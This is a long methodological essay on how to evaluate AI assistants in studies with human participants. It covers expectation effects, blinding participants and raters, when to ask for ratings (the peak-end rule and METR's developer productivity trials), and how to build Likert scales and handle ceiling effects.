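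| *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* | The keyboard is based on research | Reported a better experience | Typed better |

No participant suspected the deception, even when the interviewer asked about it, so disbelief does not explain the null result with the mouse. Sample size might explain part of it. A study of 28 people can reliably detect an effect of about d = 0.55, but reported workload was lower with the fake sensor by only about d = 0.25, which the study would usually miss. Usability scores fell from 83 out of 100 with the plain mouse to 73 with the sensor, the opposite of what a placebo effect would produce, though the difference was not significant in the researchers' more robust test. In interviews, participants still described the supposedly AI-supported mouse as "smoother" and "faster". Either the questionnaires missed a real impression or the interview questions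 encouraged people to report one.

A plausible explanation is that people know their own mouse very well and can see at once whether a click has hit the target, so their beliefs about the mouse have little effect. The quality of a travel plan is much harder to see, so expectations probably matter more for assistants. But Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock found fewer errors with a mouse labelled "new", so familiarity cannot fully explain the difference. Expectations seem to affect objective measures less than ratings, but can still affect both.

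### Overselling and underselling real models

Sham experiments don't show whether expectations persist when people use a working system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six real language models from the GPT and Claude families. Participants first saw a page that presented their model accurately, as a stronger model or as a weaker one. For example, a participant might use GPT-3.5 while believing it was GPT-5. Participants then worked with their model on an image, a job application message and a set of humorous acronyms.

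Before typing anything, people with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, against 4.79 for those with an undersold model (d = 0.66). Ratings of usefulness and ease of use differed less (d = 0.43). After the three tasks, both groups had moved towards a more realistic view, but the gap had not closed. This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because the difference in model quality should have pushed the ratings the other way. A model can only be oversold if a better one exists, so two-thirds of the oversold group were using the weakest models in the study, while two-thirds of the undersold group were using the strongest.

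The quality of the finished work varied significantly with the model participants actually used (p = 0.0006), but not with how it was described (p = 0.28). Morabito and colleagues conclude that framing did not affect quality, which is a little too strong. Their figures suggest that each step from underselling to overselling could plausibly change quality by between −0.1 and 0.4 standard deviations. A language model also graded the work, but its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.3, no better than the human raters agreed with one another. Such a noisy measure can easily miss small effects.

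The description did change how people worked. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was closer to the model's own wording. People with an undersold model wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a collaboration. (Everyone did the acronyms last, so the larger effect there may come from the task or from its position in the session.)

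Morabito and colleagues argue that the preference data behind public leaderboards measure raters' expectations at least as much as they measure the models. But their participants saw a model's name and scores before rating it. The argument is much weaker where voters compare anonymous answers, unless they can recognise a model by its style.

### How much blinding changes results in medicine

Medical researchers have studied blinding for much longer, and they disagree about how much bias its absence causes on average. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, reviewed 47 studies of the question and expressed the bias as a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means treatments look better without blinding. If blinded assessors find that a drug multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 0.50, a ratio of 0.86 means unblinded assessors would put the figure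 at 0.43.

| Who was not blinded | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Different trials | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96) |
| Patients | Different trials, adjusted for other differences | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.35) |
| Outcome assessors | Different trials | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Outcome assessors | Different trials, adjusted for other differences | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
| Outcome assessors | Blinded and unblinded assessment within the same trials | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |

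Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Trials without blinding tend to differ from blinded ones in other ways, such as whether the staff who enrolled patients could foresee which group each patient would join. Adjusting for this makes the apparent bias shrink or vanish, but each adjusted estimate comes from a single study and has a wide interval. Comparisons within the same trial avoid this problem and show a clear bias when assessors know who received the treatment.

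A separate analysis of 224 dental trials, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, found that effect sizes were 0.19 larger when neither patients nor assessors were blinded (interval 0.06 to 0.32). A bias of that size would make an assistant's true effect of d = 0.3 look like 0.49.

Subtracting 0.19 from every unblinded study of an assistant would be wrong, because the effect varies a lot around that average and rating a chatbot's helpfulness is not much like receiving dental treatment. But the medical evidence suggests starting with blinding the people who judge the outcome. The case for this is the firmest, and it is usually also the easiest kind of blinding to arrange in AI studies.

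### When participants can see that they are using AI

Participants cannot be blinded to whether they are talking to a chatbot. For this reason, researchers often report that blinding was impossible, although several partial remedies exist.

The simplest method is to compare two assistants without naming either. Both should have the same interface, the same introduction and a neutral label such as "Blue" or "Green", and the labels should be swapped at random between participants in case people prefer one colour. Researchers also need to check for clues that identify the assistants. A model's replies may reveal its name if someone asks, and one assistant may be noticeably slower or use more bullet points. If the difference under study is itself visible, as with an assistant that asks questions before it acts, participants will notice it, but researchers don't have to reveal that they favour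 that feature.

The experimenter should have no visible stake in either assistant, as Dell and colleagues recommend. They also recommend collecting facts more than opinions. Politeness is less likely to bias participants' answers to "What did the assistant do when you changed the dates?" than their answers to "Did you find it helpful?" If the developers must run the study themselves, someone from outside the team can conduct the sessions from a script.

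A sham control is suited to testing a claim about one feature. Suppose a developer adds a function that learns a traveller's preferences during the conversation. One group gets the plain assistant, a second gets the plain assistant but is told that it learns their preferences, and a third is told the same thing and gets the working function. If the groups' average ratings are 4.5, 5.0 and 5.3 out of 7, the usual comparison between the first and third groups attributes the whole 0.8-point difference to the function, although the announcement accounts for 0.5 points and the function for 0.3. With a standard deviation of 1.2, the developer needs about 36 people per group to detect a difference of 0.8 points and about 256, roughly seven times as many, to detect a difference of 0.3. The sham control also requires deception, which an ethics board has to approve and the researchers have to disclose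 afterwards.

A sham rarely works in a comparison between AI and no AI, because participants soon notice that the chatbot gives no help. An active control is more realistic. The control group gets something they could reasonably expect to help, such as a polished planning template or a good search tool, with an equally encouraging introduction. The study then estimates how much better the assistant is than that alternative. If the alternative is useful, the result will understate the assistant's benefit over having nothing.

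Whichever control they use, researchers can ask participants to rate their expectations of the assistant after reading the introduction and before starting. If average expectations are 5.1 for one assistant and 5.2 for the other, the introduction has probably not favoured either. If they are 5.8 and 4.4, expectations could explain a difference in later ratings. Kosch and colleagues suggest correcting for expectations statistically, but this only partly solves the problem, because a single question measures expectations crudely and people who expect a lot may also be more practised users. Asking can itself hint at the hypothesis, so researchers can ask only a random half of participants and check whether the other half give different ratings.

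Finally, researchers can ask participants which condition they think they were in, how sure they are and what they think the study was testing. With two conditions and 64 participants, random guessing would usually produce between 24 and 40 correct answers, so 50 would mean that the blinding had failed. The reasons for the guesses matter as much as how many were correct. If people say "It was faster, so I assumed it was the new one", the difference in speed revealed the condition. If they say "It got everything right", they may have worked out the condition from a real benefit, which should not count against the assistant. A guess after the first few minutes is easier to interpret than one at the end.

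Researchers also have to ask the question before they reveal anything. Kloft and colleagues waited until after the debriefing to ask participants whether they had believed in the sham AI. Twenty-seven said yes, 27 said partly and 10 said no, but some of the doubters may have started to doubt only once they knew the answer. Removing everyone who guessed correctly is usually a mistake, because correct guessers may differ between the conditions, which would make the remaining groups no longer comparable.

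### Blinding raters and analysts

Raters of finished work seldom need to know anything about the conditions. Someone outside the rating team can remove names, put all the plans into the same layout, delete telltale phrases such as "Here is your itinerary!" and shuffle the plans. Raters may still recognise AI-written text, so they should also guess each plan's condition, and a second analysis can check whether their scores depend on their guesses.

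Raters also should not see one another's scores, including those of an automatic judge. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of conversational ability in which a language model grades chatbots on empathy and similar qualities. In a pilot study to check this judge, five people rated 59 replies from ten conversations while the judge's scores were visible on the screen. The judge's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.87 for empathy, 0.74 for keeping to the user's persona and 0.58 for sounding human.

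People who see a number before giving their own tend to move towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a judge's scores and a person's independent scores correlate at 0.5 and have the same spread. If the person moves 30% of the way towards each score on the screen, the correlation rises to 0.73. Agreement between two people also rises, from 0.5 to 0.69, because both are moving towards the same number. High agreement among raters therefore doesn't rule out anchoring.

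The judge scored replies 5 to 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the raters in the pilot did, so the raters did not simply copy its scores. Anchoring would have narrowed this gap. If the raters' scores drifted by the same 30%, the 7.8-point gap for empathy would have been about 11 points without anchoring. The researchers acknowledge this risk and plan a larger study that reduces it. Reducing it only requires hiding the judge's score until the rater has submitted their own.

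Analysts have fewer opportunities to be swayed than raters, but each one can matter. Suppose 20 people give assistant A an average rating of 5.0 out of 7, including two who had connection problems and each gave it a 2. Excluding those two raises the average to 5.3. The exclusion may be reasonable, but an analyst who knows which group used A will more readily notice reasons to exclude people from that group than from the other. A colleague can relabel the groups X and Y and withhold any column that would reveal the condition, such as the number of questions the assistant asked. The analyst then chooses the exclusions and the statistical model and writes them down before learning which group is which.

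### Whether expectation is a nuisance or part of real use

One objection to blinding is that it removes expectations that are part of the product. Real users are never blind, because they have read the launch announcement or heard a colleague complain, and these impressions affect how they use an assistant. Kosch and colleagues discuss deliberately shaping expectations to improve people's experience, and Morabito and colleagues point out that how an organisation introduces a tool may matter as much as which tool it picks.

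This argument works for some claims. If a company wants to know how satisfied its staff will be after a particular launch, the launch is part of what it is testing. But in a study, the researcher's introduction creates the expectations, and these may be nothing like the ones users will have in a year, when the assistant is no longer new. Any competitor, including the old version relabelled as new, could also get the benefit that comes from the word "new", so that benefit is no reason to prefer the new model.

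Participants' expectations confound studies of alignment, because whether an assistant acts on its users' intentions should not depend on what they have read about it. If hearing an assistant praised beforehand makes people trust it more, but it is no more reliable, they are more likely to miss its mistakes. A study that counts this added trust in the assistant's favour mistakes a harm for a benefit.

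Researchers who care about both questions can vary the system and the description independently. Half the participants use assistant A and half use B. Among the users of each assistant, half read an enthusiastic introduction and half read a plain one. With 128 participants, 32 in each of the four groups, the study has about 80% power to detect an effect of d = 0.5 for the assistant, and the same power to detect an effect of that size for the introduction. It would need many more people to show whether the introduction helps one assistant more than the other.

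## Deciding when participants give their ratings

Blinding stops participants from favouring the researchers' own assistant, but if they rate it at the end of a session, they still have to remember what it did. One questionnaire after 20 tasks can give a different result from a short question after each task, even if participants answer both honestly.

### Four times to ask

| When participants answer | What the rating captures | Main weakness |
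|---|---|---|
| During a trial | The reaction of the moment, and when it changes | It interrupts the task, and participants don't yet know how the task will end |
| After each trial | A judgement of one finished task | The questions add up, and earlier answers influence later ones |
| After each condition | An overall impression of one assistant | It relies on memory of many trials |
| Once at the end | A comparison of all the assistants | The first assistant is the hardest to remember |

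A study can combine these, as *CollabLLM* did by asking for ratings after every three turns and again at the end.

Ratings can be collected too early. In the trip-planning example, assistant A asks questions before it acts. Participants may find the questions tiresome at the time but worthwhile once they see the plan, so a rating in the middle of the conversation could undervalue A. A rating after each trial avoids this problem and requires participants to remember only a few minutes.

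Rating a whole condition is much harder. To report the average quality of 20 trials accurately, a participant would have to recall all of them, judge each one and weight them equally. People seem to take a shortcut instead.

### The peak-end rule

The best-known demonstration is *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), in which 32 male students put one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers counterbalanced the order and asked which trial the students would rather repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

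The students also reported their discomfort continuously on a scale from 0 to 14. Their discomfort was almost the same in both trials after 60 seconds (8.4 and 8.3), then fell by an average of 2.65 points in the longer trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the longer trial. The other 11 students split almost evenly between the two trials.

Kahneman and colleagues explain this with what psychologists now call the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its final moment. The worst moments of the two trials were about equally bad, but the longer trial ended better. The students also showed duration neglect, meaning that the length of the experience had little influence on their judgement. On average they knew which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use this when choosing.

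In a replication without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the longer trial. That result alone could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), but the combined result of 46 out of 69 is unlikely to be. The same paper summarises a study of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes, in which the worst and final moments predicted patients' later judgements well, but duration did not.

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The peak and end of an experience correlated with the overall judgement at 0.58 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.66), while duration had essentially no effect. The peak and end also predicted judgements better than the beginning did.

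However, the plain average of all the moments predicted the overall judgement about as well as the peak and end did. An experience with a good peak and a good end is usually good on average too, so a rating from memory is often a reasonable substitute for the average. It is misleading mainly when the peak or end is unlike the rest.

### Endings in computer tasks

Using software is rarely as intense as cold water or a colonoscopy, and the evidence for the rule is weaker for software. *The Effects of Interaction Sequencing on User Experience and Preference* (Cockburn, Quinn and Gutwin, 2017) reviews two earlier studies by overlapping teams. One found the expected preference in only one of three comparisons of on-screen forms, and the other in only one of eight comparisons of computer games.

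Their own experiments are closer to a study of AI assistants, because they varied the points at which a program helped or got in the way. Participants dragged squares onto targets. In some tasks the square snapped into the right place, and in others it snapped to the wrong place and they had to pick it up again. In the second experiment, with 73 people, each series had 12 ordinary tasks and four with good or bad snapping. Participants compared series that differed only in where those four tasks appeared, and rated each series from −5 (extremely frustrating) to 5 (extremely satisfying).

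| Series compared | Share preferring the first | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Good snapping at the end, or at the start | 68% | 1.51 and 0.95 |
| Good snapping at the end, or in the middle | 81% | 1.97 and 1.24 |
| Bad snapping at the start, or at the end | 74% | 0.23 and −1.06 |
| Bad snapping in the middle, or at the end | 60% (not significant) | −0.03 and −0.63 |

Moving four identical tasks changed the average rating by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Putting them at the start instead of the middle made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, with 46 people and a weaker contrast between good and bad help, 63% preferred the better ending in each of two comparisons, but neither result was statistically significant.

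The effect may also fade quickly. In the comparison in the first row, 94% of participants who had just completed the series with the good ending preferred it, but only 42% of those who had completed it first did. These percentages imply that about 28 of the 37 people chose whichever series came second. A single questionnaire at the end of a session could favour the second assistant in the same way, although the comparison in the third row showed no such pattern.

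The wording of the question matters too. Cockburn and colleagues describe an experiment by Zauberman and others in which people watched a job applicant's right and wrong answers appear one by one. Late answers had more influence on people's satisfaction with the applicant, while early answers had more influence on their estimate of how many were right. Participants' answers to "How satisfied were you?" and "How often was it right?" may therefore be biased towards different parts of the same session.

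### How a mediocre assistant gets a good rating

Suppose a participant completes 20 trials with an assistant and would rate 15 of them 3 out of 5, three 2, one 5 and the last one 4. The average is 3.0. If the participant remembers only the trial rated 5 and the last one, the overall rating is (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. If the same trials had ended with one of the 2s, the overall rating would have been 3.5.

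Now suppose a steadier assistant alternates between 3 and 4 and ends on a 4. Its average is 3.5, but its peak-end rating is 4.0. It is half a point better than the other assistant on average, but participants who follow the peak-end rule would rate it half a point worse afterwards. Participants probably don't follow the rule this strictly. If they weighted the average and the peak-end rating equally, both assistants would score 3.75 and the ratings would not show the real difference.

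A study can unintentionally make every session end well by having participants work on the last task until the assistant succeeds. If researchers instead stop everyone after a fixed time, some sessions will end in the middle of a failure.

Serious failures are a bigger problem. Suppose an assistant earns a 4 in 18 trials and a 5 in one, but once plans the trip for the wrong weekend and gets a 1. The average is 3.9. If the last trial was a 4, a participant will give a 4.5 if the best trial stands out and a 2.5 if the failure does. Neither rating shows that the assistant failed badly in one of the 20 trials.

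Whether a system consistently behaves well depends on how bad its worst trials are and how often they occur. If serious failures happen in 2% of trials, a participant who completes 20 has a 33% chance of seeing one. In a study of 12 people, about four will. If those four rate the assistant 2.5 and the other eight rate it 4.0, the average is 3.5. The assistant is good almost all the time and occasionally does something unacceptable, but the average makes it look slightly disappointing for everyone.

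Even the average of trial-by-trial ratings can hide a serious failure. Researchers need to define what counts as one beforehand, check every trial for such failures (including any the participant missed), and report how many occurred and how many people they affected.

### What developers remembered about AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the evaluation organisation METR that compared what developers remembered about AI's effect with what their own records showed. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

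The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, with AI allowed on 136 and not allowed on the other 110. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long they worked on each task. After the study, they estimated in an exit survey how much AI had increased or decreased the time the tasks took.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI was allowed |
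|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

A task that takes an hour without AI would take about 48 minutes with it according to the developers' estimate, but about 71 minutes according to the measured effect.

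The developers reported the measured times themselves, but on tasks with usable screen recordings, the recordings showed that AI made the work 25% slower, close to the 24% in the reports. The times reported for individual tasks therefore contradicted the developers' overall impression. The developers also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer (correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times), so they were not simply bad at judging time.

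### Objections to the trial

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including several flaws in their design. Nobody was blinded, and some developers said that being in the study had led them to overuse AI. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, so they might have saved those without AI for when they had more energy. The researchers heard no reports of this but could not rule it out.

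Inexperience with the tools is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But AI slowed those developers down about as much as the rest. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that long practice might help. A second developer then reported having filled in the questionnaire incorrectly and having over 100 hours of experience. Including that person would bring the estimated speedup for experienced Cursor users to roughly zero.

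The developers were experts on large, mature projects with demanding standards, where an assistant has less to add. The researchers warn against generalising from them to other programmers or later AI.

The original confidence interval only just excludes zero, and an alternative method that allows for differences between developers gave a somewhat wider one. It is therefore less certain that AI slowed these developers down than that it did not save them 20% of their time.

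### METR's later work

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers (10 of them from the first trial) and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and that new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The original group's estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, although the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes it as essentially unchanged.

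METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and does nothing for the other six. The true saving is 20%, but if the developer keeps those four out of the study, the measured saving is zero.

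*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the developers' expectations were partly right, although the data still lack the tasks they held back.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while three questions about the *value* of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Respondents put the gain in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was running then, but its result doesn't directly conflict with this estimate, which came from other people and was about value. AI may help people produce better work without saving them time.

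METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected.

### What the trial shows about memory

According to METR's survey report, the first trial is the only known study to compare people's own estimates with the results of a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. The trial is strong evidence that people can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, but it is weaker evidence about why they are wrong.

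Each developer did each task only once, so nobody could remember how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. Developers had to estimate this in the exit question, whereas after each task they reported only how long the work had taken. Their estimates of the time AI saved might have been just as wrong if the researchers had asked for them after every task, so the trial does not show that asking earlier would have solved the problem.

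The study does not test the peak-end rule either, though the rule could produce such an error. If AI saves developers three hours on one task and wastes 20 minutes on each of 12 others, they lose an hour overall, but the three hours are easier to remember. Developers may also have repeated what they expected, since their estimate of the time saved barely changed, from 24% beforehand to 20% afterward, or they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests it gave them something of value.

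The size of the error is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better than those of early 2025. METR thought developers were probably already faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. A remembered time saving of 20% could now be too high, about right or too low, and researchers cannot tell which from the memory alone.

### The cost of asking often

Frequent questions take time. A five-item questionnaire after each of 20 trials with each of two assistants produces 200 answers per person, which take 20 minutes at six seconds each. Asking one question after each trial would take four minutes. Many respondents to METR's survey reported fatigue, and shortening it is the first improvement its researchers would make. In their second experiment, Cockburn and colleagues split the comparisons between two groups because they feared that too many comparisons would make participants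 insensitive to the differences.

Interruptions can also change the behaviour under study. Participants who must keep rating how well the assistant understands them may start looking for misunderstandings, or phrase their requests more carefully. Continuous ratings seem to have made little difference in the cold-water experiments, where 69% of participants chose the longer trial when they gave such ratings and 65% when they did not. But a conversation is easier to disrupt than holding a hand still in water.

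People may also adjust their answers to fit earlier ones. METR asked about value in several ways to check for consistency, and notes that respondents could have anticipated this and made their answers match. Someone who has just given a 3 might think the next trial deserves a 5 but give it a 4. Repeated questions then make an assistant look more consistent than it was, which is a serious bias in a study of consistency.

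Researchers can test for these effects by asking a random half of participants for ratings after every trial and the other half only after each condition. If the two halves give different overall ratings or do the task differently, the questions have probably changed the result.

### Practical compromises

For most comparisons of assistants, a good choice is to ask one question after each trial, such as "How well does this plan meet your needs?" Researchers can add an optional second question about whether anything went wrong. Longer questionnaires can wait until the end of each condition. If the overall rating is then 4.5 but the trial ratings average 3.0, researchers can look for an unusual peak or ending that might explain the gap, and they should report both numbers.

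Asking for ratings after only a random sample of trials reduces the burden further. If a participant's ratings of 20 trials would have a standard deviation of 1, the average from five randomly chosen trials will typically be within about 0.4 points of the full average. With 30 participants, sampling adds an error of about 0.07 points to the group average. Participants should not know in advance which trials they will rate, in case they pay more attention to those. Sampling is unsuitable for finding rare failures, because rating five of 20 trials misses, on average, three-quarters of the trials in which one occurs.

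Another option is to record the session and play parts of it back afterwards. Participants can then say what they thought at each point without having interrupted the task, and the recording reminds them of moments they would have forgotten. But they know how the task ended, and may judge an early question more kindly because it led to a good plan. Watching everything would double the length of the session, so researchers can pick clips at random and add any that show serious failures.

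Logs can record times, corrections and ignored instructions in every trial with almost no burden on participants. They can also reveal effects that participants don't notice. *Vibe Coding* describes 2025 survey data in which most developers felt that AI had boosted them, while activity logs showed that reviews of their code were taking much longer.

Researchers still have to interpret logs, particularly when estimating what would have happened without AI. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a report that contributors at Anthropic were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that AI had at least doubled researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to a public OpenAI project.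 Both methods avoid relying on developers' memory, but they rely instead on an assumption or a model's guess.

### When memory is the right measure

People decide whether to use an assistant again based on what they remember, so a retrospective rating is the natural measure for studying that decision. In the cold-water experiment, students' choice of which trial to repeat had a correlation of 0.80 with which trial they remembered as more uncomfortable, but only 0.16 with which they thought had lasted longer. A developer who wants to predict whether customers will return learns more from one overall rating than from a precise average of 20 momentary ratings.

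Some qualities also appear only over a whole session. Participants cannot easily judge from a single trial whether an assistant gradually learned a traveller's preferences or kept contradicting its earlier advice.

Researchers should then time the ratings to match the decision they want to predict. Most users don't choose an assistant seconds after finishing a task, when the influence of the last few minutes may be strongest. Researchers can ask again a week later, or give participants free access to both assistants and record how often they open each one. If people prefer the assistant that made more serious mistakes, their preference correctly predicts which one they will use, which is a reason to fix its mistakes before they start using it.

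## Building and analysing rating scales

Even when researchers time their questions well, how they word them and how they analyse the answers can each make two assistants look more alike, or more different, than participants found them.

### Items and scales

A Likert item is a statement, such as "The assistant understood what I wanted", that respondents rate on an ordered scale of agreement, usually with five or seven points. A Likert scale, as the psychologist Rensis Likert conceived it in 1932, is a set of such items about one attitude, whose scores researchers add up or average. Many papers call a single item with five possible answers a "five-point Likert scale", which makes the measure sound more reliable than it is.

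The answer to one item depends partly on its wording and on the participant's attention at that moment. Over several items, these errors tend to cancel out. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not such errors. If k items correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of their average is roughly

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Standardised Cronbach's alpha estimates a scale's reliability from the number of items and the average correlation between them, r. The usual minimum is 0.7. When r is 0.4, reliability is 0.40 for one item, 0.73 for four and 0.84 for eight. Low reliability shrinks the observed effect, because the true d is multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A true effect of 0.5 becomes 0.32 with one item and 0.43 with four, so a study with separate groups needs about 160 people per group with one item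 and 88 with four.

A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that the items measure one thing. Suppose three items ask about politeness and three about accuracy. Items on the same topic correlate at 0.8, but the two topics are unrelated. Alpha is still 0.74, and averaging all six items could give a polite but inaccurate assistant the same score as an accurate but rude one. Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, would reveal the two topics.

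Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. *Four Years in Review* (Schrum, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which 60% of participants agreed with a statement and 60% agreed with its negation. If the same people had answered both versions, at least 20% would have agreed with both.

This bias affects both assistants in a comparison, so it may not change the difference between their scores much. But it undermines claims such as "80% of users agreed that the assistant understood them", and it pushes answers towards the top of the scale. It also inflates alpha, because people who tend to agree score high on every item.

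The traditional remedy for people's tendency to agree with statements is to reverse half the items, such as "The assistant ignored things I asked for", and flip those scores before averaging. But some people misread reversed items, and an assistant that doesn't ignore a request may still misunderstand it. Schrum and colleagues found the evidence too mixed to recommend for or against reversal. Researchers can also avoid agree/disagree items by asking "How much of your request did the assistant take into account?", with answers from "none of it" to "all of it".

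### Validated scales and questions written for one study

To validate a scale, its developers define the quality they want to measure, write more items than they need, try them on a large sample and drop those that don't fit. They then check that the scores are reliable and relate to other measures as expected. Most researchers skip these steps. *The human-robot interaction scale database* (Saad, Roesler et al., 2026) cites a count of robotics conference papers from 2015 to 2021 in which 815 of the 889 papers that used scales relied on custom ones. The 815 include papers that altered a validated scale, because a changed scale has to be validated again.

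Saad and colleagues rated 53 scales with a checklist of 13 questions, such as whether the developers tested at least ten participants per item. A scale's popularity is a poor guide to its rating. In the online database at George Mason University, the widely used Godspeed scale for impressions of robots scores 23 out of 100, while the General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale scores 100. The ratings partly reflect how fully the developers described their work, and a high rating doesn't make a scale suitable for a particular study. For example, the top-rated trust scale includes the item "I knew the gripper would not drop the components", which doesn't apply to a travel assistant.

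Researchers who want to know whether people felt understood by a chatbot may have to write their own items. This is reasonable if they publish the exact wording, report the reliability and test whether the scale can detect an obvious failure. A pilot could include an assistant designed to ignore half of each request. If people give it nearly the same score as the normal version, the items don't measure whether people felt understood.

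Schrum and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used Likert-type questionnaires and were presented at the leading conference on human-robot interaction from 2016 to 2019. They judged that only three used correctly designed and properly tested scales.

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Had a questionable scale design, such as too few items or no reported alpha | 37% |
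| Used tests such as the t-test on single items without checking for skew | 21% |
| Gave means and standard deviations for single items | 31% |
| Did not report checking a test's assumptions | 56% |
| Tested related items separately without correcting for the number of tests | 11% |

Schrum and colleagues later extended the review to 2020. According to Saad and colleagues, 72.5% of the Likert scales in that longer period did not meet accepted standards for development or validation.

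The figure of three out of 110 sounds worse than it is, because a paper could fail by not mentioning a check for normally distributed errors, which matters little in a large sample. Schrum and colleagues say that their count does not mean any paper's conclusions are wrong, and admit that their own earlier work had similar faults. The weak scale designs are more worrying, because statistical tests cannot correct for a question that measures the wrong thing.

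### How a ceiling shrinks differences

To see what a ceiling effect does to an average, suppose people's true opinions of an assistant follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. Anyone whose opinion is above 5 has to answer 5. (For simplicity, people can give fractions, and the bottom of the scale doesn't matter.) The average answer is then

5 − [(5 − μ)Φ(5 − μ) + φ(5 − μ)]

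where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left.

| True mean | Answers at 5 | Observed mean | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16% | 3.92 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 50% | 4.60 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 84% | 4.92 | 0.26 |

The true means are one point apart, but the observed gaps are 0.68 between the first two and 0.32 between the last two. Answers also vary less near the top, so the effect size falls less than the raw gap, from 1.0 to 0.93 for the first pair and 0.70 for the last. A study comparing the last two needs about twice as many participants as it would without the ceiling.

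Suppose the true mean is 5 for an AI travel planner and 6 for a human expert. If a study with 12 raters in each group finds exactly the expected averages of 4.60 and 4.92, the 95% interval for the expert's lead is about −0.07 to 0.70. The difference isn't significant, so the developer may announce that the AI matched the expert, even though the expert is better by one standard deviation, an advantage that most raters had no way to express.

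Ceilings can also distort interactions, which occur when the benefit of an assistant depends on who uses it or on the task. The next table applies the same formula to a switch from assistant B to assistant A.

| | Novices' true gain | Experts' true gain | Novices' observed gain | Experts' observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An interaction appears | 1.0 (from 4 to 5) | 1.0 (from 5 to 6) | 0.68 | 0.32 |
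| An interaction disappears | 0.5 (from 4 to 4.5) | 1.5 (from 5 to 6.5) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| An interaction reverses | 1.0 (from 4 to 5) | 2.0 (from 5 to 7) | 0.68 | 0.39 |

In the first row, a paper might report that A helps novices twice as much as experts, although A helps both groups equally. An interaction in which novices prefer A and experts prefer B is more trustworthy, because a ceiling alone cannot produce that pattern if opinions of the two assistants are equally spread out.

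If two assistants' ratings are not equally spread out, a ceiling on the scale can make one look better even when the assistants are equally good. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression with ceiling or floor*, simulated 100 people with two scores each. The true averages were equal, but the second scores were 1.5 times as spread out. When 30% of the first scores were at the ceiling, an ordinary t-test found a significant difference 46% of the time instead of 5%. With 500 people it did so 99% of the time. An assistant that divides opinion can look worse than one that everybody likes moderately, because the scale cuts off its highest ratings.

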